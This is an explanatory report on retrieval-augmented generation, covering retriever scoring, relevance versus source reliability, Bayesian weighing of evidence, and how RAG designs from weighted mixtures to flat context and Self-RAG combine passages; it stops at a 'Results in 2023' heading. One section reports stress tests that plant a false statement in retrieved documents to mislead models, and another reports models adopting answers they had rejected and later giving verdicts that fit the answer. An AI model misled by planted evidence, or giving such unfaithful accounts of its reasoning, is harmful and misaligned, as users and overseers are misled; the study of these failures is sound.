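# Retrieval-augmented generation and its limits for evidence-based answers: flat context versus structured evidence

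## Retrieval, evidence and what an evidence-based answer should convey

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. A search component finds text relevant to the question, the system adds that text to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from the question and the text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, with models that searched Wikipedia. RAG systems now answer questions from medical literature, company files and the open web.

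Someone who asks a retrieval-augmented system whether a drug is safe usually also wants to know how good the sources are, whether they reached the same conclusion independently or copied one another, and how much doubt remains. An evidence-based answer should convey these things along with its conclusion. The vocabulary for them comes partly from search research and partly from probability theory.

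### Language models, context and parametric memory

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. A Claude token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

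Such a model can get a fact from two places. One is its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without retrieved text. The name comes from the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the recall of facts emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text rather than by design. For example, Lewis and colleagues gave BART, the 400-million-parameter model they built on, the opening words "The Sun", and it completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* without a document to read from.

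The other place is the context, which is the text in the model's input when it answers, including the question, any earlier conversation and any documents. The context window is the maximum length of this text. Current flagship Claude models take up to a million tokens, which Anthropic equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

A model's parametric memory stops at the end of training and holds nothing from a firm's private files, and a reader cannot look up where a remembered fact came from. RAG fills these gaps by putting facts into the context, and Anthropic recommends it for up-to-date information, specialist knowledge and explicit citation. RAG systems are also easy to update. Lewis and colleagues showed that swapping the document collection updates the system's knowledge.

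### How a retriever finds passages

The retriever searches for passages, short pieces of text that papers also call chunks or documents, and passes them to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Search is still necessary with a large context window. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. Together these contain about two billion words, thousands of times what a million-token window can hold.

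Their retriever, which Lewis and colleagues then adopted, uses an encoder network to turn each passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, in advance. When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies each number in the question's vector by the number in the same position in the passage's vector and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is the passage's score, and the system sends the k passages with the highest scores (usually 20 to 100) to the next component. If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (2, 1) would score 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 with a passage at (3, 1) and 2×0 + 1×4 = 4 with a passage at (0, 4), so the first passage would rank higher.

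The encoders learn from questions paired with passages that answer them. Training raises each question's score with its paired passage relative to its scores with other passages. The encoders can then match a question to a passage that expresses the same meaning in different words. For example, a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* can retrieve a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron", which a keyword search would tend to miss. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the encoders' top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword method. BM25 did better on SQuAD, where annotators wrote the questions with the passage in front of them and so reused its words.

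Representing each text as a single vector also puts a hard limit on which sets of documents a search can return. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved a minimum vector length d for every possible set of k documents out of n to rank first for some question, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores inside and outside the set: d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ), where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With a gap of 0.2, sets of 1,000 out of ten million documents need at least 4,257 numbers per vector, and the largest vectors in research have around 4,096. Some combinations of documents therefore cannot be retrieved together, whatever the question, and the generator gets no sign that anything is missing.

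The retrieval score is a single number for how close a passage is to the question. Even when it measures closeness well, it doesn't account for who wrote the passage or how often that writer is right.

### Relevance, reliability and support

Relevance is how closely a passage bears on a question, whether or not what it says is true. The textbook account in Stanford NLP Group's *Information retrieval system evaluation* defines it by the need behind the query. A page doesn't help someone who wants to know whether red wine protects the heart better than white just because it contains the words "wine", "red", "white" and "heart". Current instructions for judging documents, such as those in *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026), likewise warn that sharing a topic with the question does not make a document relevant, and that a poorly written document can still be relevant.

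A relevant passage may still do little to improve the answer. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) describes a test on 2,724 questions that kept the generator fixed and varied only the choice and order of the retrieved passages. Relevance scores did not reliably predict answer quality, and they were less reliable with five passages in the input than with one.

Reliability is the probability that what a source reports is correct. Its difference from relevance is easiest to see in health searches. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of search systems on health questions, part of a long-running series at the US standards institute, NIST. One question was whether WD-40, a spray lubricant, helps arthritis. A page that tells sufferers to rub it on their joints is relevant but wrong. The track ranks such pages last, below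 useless pages, because readers are more likely to act on a wrong answer to the question they asked.

A passage supports a claim when the passage, if true, gives reason to believe the claim. A passage can be relevant to a question without supporting any answer to it. For example, a long page on burns and cold treatment that reaches no conclusion is useful to someone asking "Should I apply ice to a burn?", but it supports neither yes nor no. Clarke and colleagues gave useful pages of this sort a separate grade, "unclear".

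A passage can support an answer without being reliable, because support only means that the passage would back the answer if it were true. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept a question and its correct answer fixed and edited one assertion in the evidence so that it backed a chosen wrong answer. They then measured how often the edit misled a model on questions it had answered correctly without retrieval. A model that goes along with the edit has read its evidence accurately, which is why Zhou and colleagues distinguish adherence to evidence from factual reliability. Igbekele and Daramola (2026) make the same distinction for answers in *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, where faithfulness is how well an answer sticks to the retrieved sources and correctness is whether it is accurate.

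Human judges can assess these properties separately when asked. The TREC Health Misinformation Track (2020) instructed assessors to record the answer a document contained, not the answer they believed, and to judge credibility independently of usefulness. Models seem to handle some of these distinctions better than others. In the *BELIEFRAG* (2026) experiments, models ignored irrelevant passages more easily than they resisted plausible false ones.

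### Prior, posterior and the doubt that remains

Suppose a town library is shut on one weekday in five. Before looking anything up, a reader should give a probability of 0.2 to the claim that it was shut last Tuesday. This degree of belief before the evidence is called the prior. The reader then finds an online notice listing the library as shut that day, from a site that is right 80% of the time, whether the library is open or shut. The reader's degree of belief after taking the notice into account is called the posterior.

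Odds make it easy to get from the prior probability to the posterior. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The notice would appear with probability 0.8 if the library was shut and 0.2 if it was open, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio: 1/4 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5.

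Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the prior log-odds are −1.39 and the notice adds 1.39, giving 0, which means an even chance. Positive values favour the claim and negative values count against it. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends the log form mainly because it makes the strength of a piece of evidence easier to grasp. The statistician I. J. Good surveyed this idea in *Weight of Evidence*. The weight of a piece of evidence is the amount it adds to the log-odds, which is 1.39 for the notice. The weights of several reports also add up if the reports' errors are independent.

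Residual uncertainty is the doubt that should remain after all the retrieved evidence has been taken into account. It is easily confused with weak support. In the library example, the notice is decent evidence because it multiplies the odds by four, but the resulting probability is still only 0.5. Starting from a prior of 0.5, the same notice would give a posterior of 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes' Theorem* traces this distinction to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who separated how firmly the total evidence establishes a hypothesis from how much a new item increases that firmness. Reliability is a third quantity, and a reader who adopted the site's 80% as their own confidence would be too sure by thirty percentage points.

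A posterior of one half can also arise because the search found nothing or because it found two equally good sources that contradict each other. *ERA* (2026) makes a related point about RAG systems, that a single uncertainty figure obscures whether the doubt comes from ignorance or from conflicting information. The difference affects what the system should do next. The method in *EvidentialRAG* (2026) answers directly when the evidence is consistent, explains the disagreement when a conflict matters, and abstains when the evidence does not support an answer.

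Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. If a system gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence and about eighty are right, it is calibrated at that level. If sixty are right, it is overconfident. Calibration is measured over many answers, whereas residual uncertainty concerns the evidence on one question, so a well-calibrated system may still have weighed a particular case badly. A program that replied "50%" to every question in a set where half the true answers are yes would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Retrieval does not guarantee calibration. *Entropic Claim Resolution* (2026) cites benchmark results in which noisy retrieval made overconfident errors worse.

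### The bridge

One example will serve to compare the methods. The question is whether a certain bridge was closed to lorries on a certain day. Nothing is known beforehand, so the prior is one half. The retriever returns four passages:

- an entry in the road authority's log, according to which the bridge was closed to lorries. The log is right 90% of the time.
- three news items, according to which lorries could cross. All three copy the same press report, which is right 70% of the time, and no newsroom checked it.

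Both percentages apply whether the bridge was open or closed, and the log and the press report do not share a source. All four passages are equally relevant because each is about this bridge, this day and this restriction.

The ranking therefore does not help, and the usual notion of relevance does not account for the copying. Stanford NLP Group's *Critiques and justifications of the concept of relevance* points out that most retrieval systems score documents against queries and not against each other, so a page can count as highly relevant while repeating what the reader has already seen. Counting passages gives three to one for an open bridge, while trusting the best source leads to the conclusion that it was closed. Neither method shows how sure to be, which a haulier routing a lorry or contesting a fine would also want to know.

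Systems usually give these passages to a generator as flat context, meaning plain text placed one passage after another, with no separate record of their reliability, agreement or common origin. Any weighing then happens inside the network's computation, with no stated rule or weights that a person could inspect. This is called implicit aggregation. With structured evidence, software turns the passages into explicit claims with weights, source links and relations of support or conflict before the answer is written. A stated formula, called a fusion rule, can then combine the claims into one degree of belief.

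An answer about the bridge should reflect the 90%, the 70%, the single origin of the three news items and the remaining doubt. Which of these does a RAG system represent, and does it do so in the retriever's scores, the text of the context, the generator's network or a record created before the answer?

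## How RAG systems combine passages: from a weighted mixture to flat context

The first RAG models, from Lewis and colleagues, combined passages in a sum weighted by retrieval score, so anyone who ran them could work out how much each passage had contributed to an answer. Most systems since then use flat context, placing the passages one after another in the prompt. Answers improved, but users can no longer see a weight for each passage.

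### The weighted sum in the first RAG models

The generator in this system never reads two passages together. The system pairs the question with one passage at a time and runs the generator on each pair, which gives one probability per passage for any possible answer. It then averages these probabilities, with more weight on the passages that scored higher in the search. In RAG-Sequence, one of the two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

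p(y | x) ≈ Σ R(z | x) · Π G(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The sum Σ runs over each passage z in the top k. R(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives passage z for the question x. The product Π runs over the tokens of the answer, where yᵢ is the i-th token and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ are the ones before it. G is the probability that the generator writes yᵢ next, given the question, the passage and the answer so far. Multiplying the G terms gives the probability that the generator would write the whole answer from this passage alone. The formula is approximate because the sum leaves out every passage below the top k.

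The system computes the weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each passage's dot product score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results so that the weights add up to one. Two passages with scores of 7 and 4, as in the earlier example, would get weights of 0.95 and 0.05.

RAG-Token, the other version, swaps the order of the sum and the product:

p(y | x) ≈ Π Σ R(z | x) · G(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

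RAG-Token averages over the passages again for each token, so different passages can supply different words. For example, take a two-word answer and two equally weighted passages. One passage gives the first word a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the other passage gives the reverse. RAG-Sequence gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the whole answer from each passage, so the average is 0.16. RAG-Token averages each word's probability first, which gives 0.5 per word and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the answer. The two formulas agree when the answer is a single token, such as yes or no.

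With either formula, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a word the system has written came from a particular passage. This is the passage's weight times the probability it gave to the word, divided by the sum of that product over all passages. Lewis and colleagues plotted these probabilities for a quiz clue about Hemingway. One passage dominated at the start of *A Farewell to Arms* and another at the start of *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the probabilities evened out because the generator could finish the title from parametric memory.

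On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence matched a reference answer exactly for 44.5% of questions and RAG-Token for 44.1%, compared with 34.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the generator still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Parametric memory therefore contributes to every term of the sum through G, and the formula has no separate weight for it.

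The training data paired questions with answers but did not label which passage to use. Training adjusted the generator and the question encoder together, raising the weight of passages from which the generator produced the correct answer. This ties the weights loosely to usefulness, though they still measure relevance.

### The bridge as a weighted average

The answer to the bridge question is one word, and "yes" means that the bridge was closed to lorries. All four passages are equally relevant, so each gets a weight of 0.25. Suppose that the generator repeats whatever passage it reads. It then gives "yes" a probability of 1 when it reads the road authority's log and 0 when it reads any of the three news items. The mixture is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25. This is the share of passages that support "yes", and the calculation uses neither the 90% nor the 70%.

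A generator that accounted for source reliability might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 based on the log and 0.3 based on a news item. The mixture would then be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, which still favours an open bridge. If the retriever had found only one of the three copies, the weights would be one half each and the result would be 0.6. The two reprints therefore change the answer without adding any information.

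A mixture also fails to become more confident when independent sources agree. Suppose two independent notices, each right 80% of the time, both list the library as shut, and the prior is one half. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by four twice, which gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The mixture gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. With ten such notices it would still give 0.8, because a weighted average cannot exceed the highest value being averaged.

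The weighted sum does not accumulate support from agreeing passages because it assumes that the answer comes from a single passage. Lewis and colleagues treat that passage as a latent (unobserved) variable, and the weights express uncertainty about which passage it is. In RAG-Token, this assumption applies to each token separately. A second passage that agrees is therefore only another possible source of the answer. To accumulate support, a rule has to treat every passage as an observation that would be more or less likely depending on the facts.

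### How concatenation replaced the mixture

A generator that reads passages one at a time also cannot connect them. For example, one passage might give the road authority's rule that a bridge closes to lorries in winds above 50 miles per hour, and another might report gusts of 60 on a particular day. Neither passage alone shows whether the bridge was closed to lorries that day, so an average of the two separate readings is close to a guess. A generator that reads both passages together can conclude that it was closed.

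Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, moved the combining step into the network. Their generator, like BART, has an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the answer from those vectors. The encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question, and the decoder uses the vectors of all the passages at once, hence the name Fusion-in-Decoder. This design does not weight passages by R(z | x) or sum over them.

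Fusion-in-Decoder matched a reference answer on 51.4% of Natural Questions, against 44.5% for the original RAG. A version with 220 million parameters, about half as many as BART, still reached 48.2%, so model size doesn't explain the gain. Part of it came from the 100 passages the system read. Going from 10 passages to 100 improved accuracy by 3.5% on Natural Questions and by 6% on TriviaQA. Izacard and Grave took this as evidence that such models are good at combining information from several passages. It is weaker evidence that they weigh passages well, because more passages also make it more likely that the answer appears somewhere in the input. These questions also have short answers that a model can pick out without resolving any conflict.

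Fusion-in-Decoder kept one useful property of the mixture. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that the order of the passages does not affect the answer, because the encoder receives no information about a passage's position in the list.

The mixture remained in use for a time in systems built on large commercial models, whose internals outside researchers could not change. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, decided against placing all the documents in front of the question because the context windows of the time held too few of them. Instead, they ran the model once per document and took a weighted average of its predictions for the next token, as RAG-Token does. The weights came from cosine similarity, a measure of closeness between two vectors that runs from −1 to 1. Each weight was proportional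 to e raised to the power of the similarity, so no document could count more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as another. Two documents with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 would get weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which is close to a plain average. The method still raised the score of Codex, an OpenAI model, from 68.3 to 71.4 on a large set of exam questions.

Context windows then grew and the constraint disappeared. *Beyond Independent Passages* (2025) describes the change as a move from joining the question to one document at a time towards appending all the documents, so that the model can reason across them. The input is now the question followed by every passage, usually in the order of retrieval, and the formula is simply

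p(y | x, z₁…zₖ) = Π G(yᵢ | x, z₁…zₖ, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

This is flat context. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) notes that the model can integrate the content of several documents, but the method does not explicitly represent a probability for each one. At most, the order of the passages reflects their retrieval scores. The backward calculation that showed which passage was behind each word of the Hemingway clue no longer works, because there are no separate readings to compare.

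Flat context preserves the text of all four passages about the bridge, so a generator could detect that the three news items share the same wording and that the log comes from the authority that closes the road. In the mixture, the generator reads one passage at a time and cannot detect the repetition. However, flat context doesn't require the model to use this information. Some later systems restore explicit judgements, as Self-RAG does by having the generator grade its passages.

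The mixture has also returned with a new weighting scheme in *BERAG* (2026), a method for answering questions about images. A small trained network sets a starting weight for each document, and Bayes' rule then updates the weights, giving more influence to documents that made the answer so far likely. The updated weights reflect which document the answer is coming from, not whether its claim is true. A yes-or-no answer ends before any update can affect it, so the mixture uses only the starting weights. A trained weight could favour the road authority's log if training had rewarded that, but the result would still be an average.

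### What a model does with a proposed answer

When the network itself combines the passages, researchers have to infer the rule from the model's behaviour. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, did this for a simple case in which a single message, from a software tool or a user rather than a retrieved passage, proposes an answer. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve openly available models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with tasks from arithmetic to genetics.

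In one of their examples, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator reports 137. Before the model sees the report, the experimenters record q, the probability it gives to each possible answer. They then show the report and record the new probabilities, p. Their evidence-integration law relates the two for the proposed answer v and any other answer y:

log [p(v) / p(y)] = w · log [q(v) / q(y)] + t

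The left side is the log-odds of the proposed answer after the evidence, and the bracket on the right holds the odds before it. The prior weight w is how much of its earlier estimate the model carries over. The evidence tilt t is how far the message pushes the model towards v. The tilt can depend on where the message came from, how well the model could have solved the problem alone, and whether the model's own check of v affects its answer.

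Bayes' theorem requires w = 1, because the prior log-odds should enter the sum in full. It also fixes the tilt t, which should depend only on how often the source is right and how likely it is to make this particular mistake. When there are only two possible answers, the second factor drops out and t is the log-odds of the source's reliability, or 1.39 for a source that is right 80% of the time. With w = 1, the law then gives −1.39 + 1.39 = 0, which matches the library calculation.

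To measure w, Kawada and Kellis proposed several answers to the same arithmetic problem, to which the model had assigned different prior probabilities. If the model updated correctly, each extra unit of prior log-odds would add one unit to the final log-odds. In all nine models on this test, it added only 0.20 to 0.65. In the library example, a reader with a prior weight in this range and a correct tilt would reach a probability between 0.62 and 0.75 instead of the correct 0.5. The reader would find the notice too convincing because they gave too little weight to the fact that the library is usually open.

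The prior weight also depended on the source of the message. When fitted separately for each source, it was 0.30 to 0.85 when a user proposed the answer and 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool did. One small model, Gemma-4-E4B, kept none of its prior log-odds after a tool report. On tasks other than arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis found weights from 0.13 to 0.69 across 51 combinations of model and task.

Even when the prior weight w is low, a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer that was already plausible under its prior, because w is still above zero. Gemma-4-31B accepted 65.4% of proposals that matched its own most common mistake, compared with 6.4% of other wrong values of similar size. If the same holds for retrieved text, a passage that repeats a popular misconception will mislead the model more often than one with an unusual error, even if their sources are equally reliable.

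The law simplifies by assuming that a message pushes up only the answer it proposes. In the experiments, the proposed answer received between 31% and 60% of the total push, and the rest spread to other answers. The tasks were also synthetic, with answers that a program could check. Kawada and Kellis leave open how common the same failures are in deployed systems.

### Checks that do not affect the answer

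The most striking result concerns models that could tell a proposal was wrong. In one task, Kawada and Kellis gave each model a logical formula, made of conditions on true-or-false variables, and a proposed way to satisfy it. Finding a solution to such a formula is hard, but checking one is easy, because you only have to go through the conditions in turn. In separate trials, they asked each model to judge the proposal and to solve the problem with the proposal in view.

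When they had room to work through the check, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid proposals. In the other trials, which asked them to solve the formula, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid proposal when asked to judge it and adopted every one when asked to solve the formula. On tasks from physics and molecular biology, the adoption rate after a correct rejection ranged from 42% to 99.4%.

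The models may have adopted wrong answers partly because they answered too quickly. On the physics and biology tasks, ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer of the 4,096 tokens available for reasoning before an answer, and they may not have performed the check unless asked. Gemma-4-31B was the exception, and its adoption of wrong answers fell from 45% when its reasoning was shortest to 21% when it was longest. Models that reason at length by default might therefore do better. Even so, a model in a RAG system that can explain on request why an official log is better evidence than a copied press report may not apply that judgement when it writes an answer.

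Asking the model afterwards how it weighed the evidence doesn't solve the problem, because its account is weak evidence of how the weighing happened. In a further experiment on 60 problems, Kawada and Kellis replaced part of the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B with the state from a run in which it had not adopted the proposal. Replacing the part that can be read out as words left the adoption rate at 46.7%. Replacing the remainder brought it to zero, and the model's verdict on the proposal, when asked for after the answer, changed to fit the new answer. This split depends on the method used to define the readable part, and with a different method the readable part carried most of the effect.

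Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared models' hidden states, the lists of numbers from which they predict the next token, with and without actual retrieved documents in the input. Documents on an unrelated question changed the hidden state a lot, while relevant documents changed it little. Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents mostly confirm what a model already knows, and that they often have too little influence on questions beyond the model's knowledge.

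The second conclusion is too pessimistic about the answers. Yeh and Li define a hard question as one that the model gets wrong without documents. With one relevant document, the standard version of Gemma3-27B answered 65.2% of the hard trivia questions correctly, so a small movement of the hidden state was often enough to change the answer. However, 27.8% of the answers were still wrong. On questions that the same model had answered correctly without documents, it declined to answer 97.6% of the time when given only an unrelated document. A version that had not been trained to act as an assistant stayed correct on 89.4% of such questions. The weight a model gives to its own knowledge thus depends heavily on its training, and flat context provides no way to adjust it.

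### One false statement in the evidence

An instruction in the prompt is the obvious way to influence how a model weighs passages. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this helps, using edited evidence. Among the questions a model had answered correctly without documents, their misleading rate is the percentage on which it switched to the wrong answer planted in the evidence.

Seven of the fifteen systems were commercial or other large models available over the internet, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (their developers have since released newer models). Four were open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The other four were search agents trained by reinforcement learning, which in this case rewarded them for finding answers through search. Zhou and colleagues switched off live search so that every system read the same documents.

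Each system was tested under two instructions. The strict one told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft one told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The answer appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the edited document. The table gives the average misleading rates on TriviaQA, in percent.

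| Systems | Instruction | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models (7) | Strict | 20.3 | 20.2 | 25.3 |
| | Soft | 8.6 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Small open models (4) | Strict | 34.5 | 34.1 | 42.5 |
| | Soft | 22.9 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Search agents (4) | Strict | 47.7 | 44.2 | 52.2 |
| | Soft | 36.9 | 35.7 | 40.1 |

The strict instruction made every system easier to mislead on all three sets of questions, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. The direction is expected, since the strict instruction tells the model to follow the documents, but the size of the effect matters, and the soft instruction did not bring the rate close to zero. Medical exam questions gave similar results. GPT-5.6 switched to the planted answer on 21.4% of the American exam questions under the strict instruction and on 9.8% under the soft one.

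Zhou and colleagues ran a separate test of whether trusting the documents more also corrects more mistakes, with 500 questions on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The strict instruction raised the rate at which false evidence overturned correct answers by 14.0 percentage points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen. When the models had first answered wrongly, accurate documents corrected the answer about 72% of the time under either instruction. The strict instruction changed that rate by −2.1 points for Llama and +0.1 for Qwen, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

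The search agents were the easiest systems to mislead. Even under the soft instruction, their average rate on TriviaQA was between 35.7% and 40.1%, more than three times that of the large models. Agents rewarded for using search results may have learned to rely on them whatever the prompt says. The comparison does not establish this, because the agents also differ from the other systems in other ways, and because each system's rate covers a different set of questions, those it got right unaided.

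The design rules out some simpler explanations. With unedited documents, the two small models almost never gave the planted answer (at most 0.3% of the time), so the edits led to it. Human reviewers accepted 88.1% of a sample of 1,000 edits as fluent, consistent and supportive of the wrong answer, and the gap between instructions grew slightly when Zhou and colleagues kept only the accepted edits. The absolute rates are less robust. Under the soft instruction, Llama-3-8B switched answers about 51% of the time in the 500-question test but between 23% and 31% of the time in the main test, which used different documents and a different set-up. Neither figure is an estimate of a real product's error rate.

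An instruction of this kind applies to the documents as a whole and doesn't distinguish one passage from another. In the bridge example, a strict prompt would require the model to accept both the log and the news items, although they contradict each other. A soft prompt would direct it to use its own knowledge, which includes nothing on the matter. Instructions that name particular sources as more trustworthy are a different kind of test, and belong with the evidence on whether models take a passage's source into account.

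### The effect of position and order

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made passage position a well-known problem for RAG. The models of the time answered best when the document with the answer came first or last in a long input, and worse when it was in between.

Newer tests give clearer evidence that a false statement is most misleading at the end of a document. On TriviaQA with the strict instruction, the average misleading rate across all fifteen systems was 37.0% with the false statement at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The order was the same on the other two sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on 300 questions with two models, this time with margins of error. Under the strict instruction, the misleading rate was about ten percentage points higher at the end than in the middle for both models. The difference between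 the beginning and the middle was too small to distinguish from chance, as were all the differences under the soft instruction.

These figures describe the place of a statement within a single document. For RAG, the order of the documents matters more, since the retriever sets it. The 500-question test moved the entire false document between the first, second and last of four places. With the soft instruction, putting it last rather than first raised the misleading rate by 6.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 8.1 for Qwen3-8B. With the strict instruction, the increase was 11.6 points for Qwen and 3.8 for Llama, the latter within the margin of error. Document order made a difference even though the inputs were under 400 tokens long, and a model was unlikely to lose track of anything in them. The results do not settle whether current models still overlook the middle of very long inputs.

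The evidence-integration law may explain why the last item would count most. If a model discounts its earlier opinion whenever a message arrives, a second message reduces the effect of the first. Suppose two independent notices contradict each other about the library, each is right 80% of the time, and the prior is one half. The notices should cancel out in either order, leaving a probability of 0.5. But with a prior weight of 0.4, the second notice shrinks the first's contribution to the log-odds from 1.39 to 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.55 and then subtracts 1.39, so the model gives a probability of 0.70 to whichever notice came last.

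Kawada and Kellis tested this by showing nine models two messages in both orders. The later message counted for more in every model, though by less than the law predicts. At the strength they measured, the last notice about the library would have a probability of 0.53 to 0.65 rather than 0.70. Exact repeats of a message had much less effect than a second message with different wording, so models discount some copies, but they may not discount a news item that rewrites a press report.

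In flat context, the answer about the bridge may depend on whether the log comes before or after the three news items. Because all four passages are equally relevant, tiny differences in their retrieval scores would decide that order. The weighted mixture didn't have this problem, because a sum is the same in any order, and neither did Fusion-in-Decoder.

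## Self-reflective retrieval: what Self-RAG and Corrective RAG judge

With flat context, any judgement about the passages happens inside the network and leaves no record. Two methods from 2023 and 2024 grade the passages explicitly. In Self-RAG, the generator writes the grades while it answers. In Corrective RAG, a small separate model grades the passages first, and the grades determine which text reaches the generator. (Corrective RAG has the same initials as the CRAG benchmark, an unrelated test set for RAG systems.)

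### The four reflection tokens

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds a small set of "reflection tokens", of four kinds, to the vocabulary of Llama 2, an openly available language model. The model writes these tokens between the ordinary words of its answer, and each one is a short judgment.

| Token | What the verdict is based on | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The question and the answer so far | Yes, no, or continue with the current passage |
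| Relevant | The question and one passage | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Supported | The question, one passage and one sentence of the answer | Fully, partially, or not supported (which includes contradicted) |
| Useful | The question and the answer | 1 to 5 |

Relevance and support mean roughly what they did earlier, though full support requires the whole sentence to follow from the passage. Asai and colleagues define the usefulness token as a rating of how helpful and informative the answer seems, whether or not it is factual, so it doesn't measure overall quality.

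### How the model learns to write them

Labelling every sentence by hand would have been expensive, so Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label several thousand examples of each kind. They then trained a copy of Llama 2, the critic, to reproduce GPT-4's labels. On examples held back from training, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval decisions, 93.5% of support labels, 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness ratings. Asai and colleagues checked only 20 of GPT-4's labels of each kind against their own judgement, and agreed with 80% to 95% of them.

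GPT-4's instructions for the support labels were to check only whether the evidence backed a sentence, without using outside knowledge to decide whether the sentence was true. By this standard, a critic is correct to label a false sentence "fully supported" when a false passage says the same thing.

The critic next labeled about 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Wherever it judged that a passage would help with a sentence in the answer, the retriever fetched several and the critic graded each one. A program then inserted one passage before the sentence, along with its labels. It preferred relevant passages that at least partially supported the sentence, and chose the one with the highest retrieval score among them. The generator learned to predict the next token of this annotated text, apart from the inserted passages, and could then write the labels without the critic.

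In these examples, the answer came first and the procedure then searched for a passage to support it. Each sentence came with at most one new passage, so the generator was not trained to compare two accounts of the same fact.

### How Self-RAG chooses a sentence

At answer time, the generator first assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" for retrieval. The system searches if the share of "yes" is above a threshold, which Asai and colleagues set at 0.2 for most tasks, so it often searches even when "no" is more likely. The retriever returns five to ten passages. The generator reads each passage separately, as in the original RAG models, and for each one writes a relevance label, a candidate for the next sentence, a support label and a usefulness rating.

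The original RAG models averaged over the passages, whereas Self-RAG picks a winner. Each candidate gets a score:

f = p + 1.0 · r + 1.0 · s + 0.5 · u

Here p is the probability the generator gives to the sentence, given the question, the passage and the answer so far. The relevance score r is the probability of "relevant" divided by the combined probability of the two relevance labels. The support score s is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported". The usefulness score u is the probability-weighted average of the ratings 1 to 5, which count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

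For example, suppose p is 0.6 and the model gives "relevant" a probability of 0.9. It gives "fully supported" 0.7 and "partially supported" 0.2, so s is 0.8. It gives a rating of 5 a probability of 0.6 and a rating of 4 a probability of 0.4, so u is also 0.8. The score is 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.7, out of a possible 3.5. After each sentence, the system keeps the two best partial answers and extends both, then returns the best complete answer. This is a beam search with a width of two.

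The weights 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 reflect the user's priorities, and anyone running the model can change them without retraining it. When Asai and colleagues raised the weight on support, citations became more accurate but the text less fluent, because longer, more fluent answers contain more claims that the passages do not fully back. A user can also set a hard rule that discards any sentence labelled unsupported. However, each weight applies to a kind of token and is the same for every passage, so no weight can make an official log count for more than a news item.

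### Results in 2023

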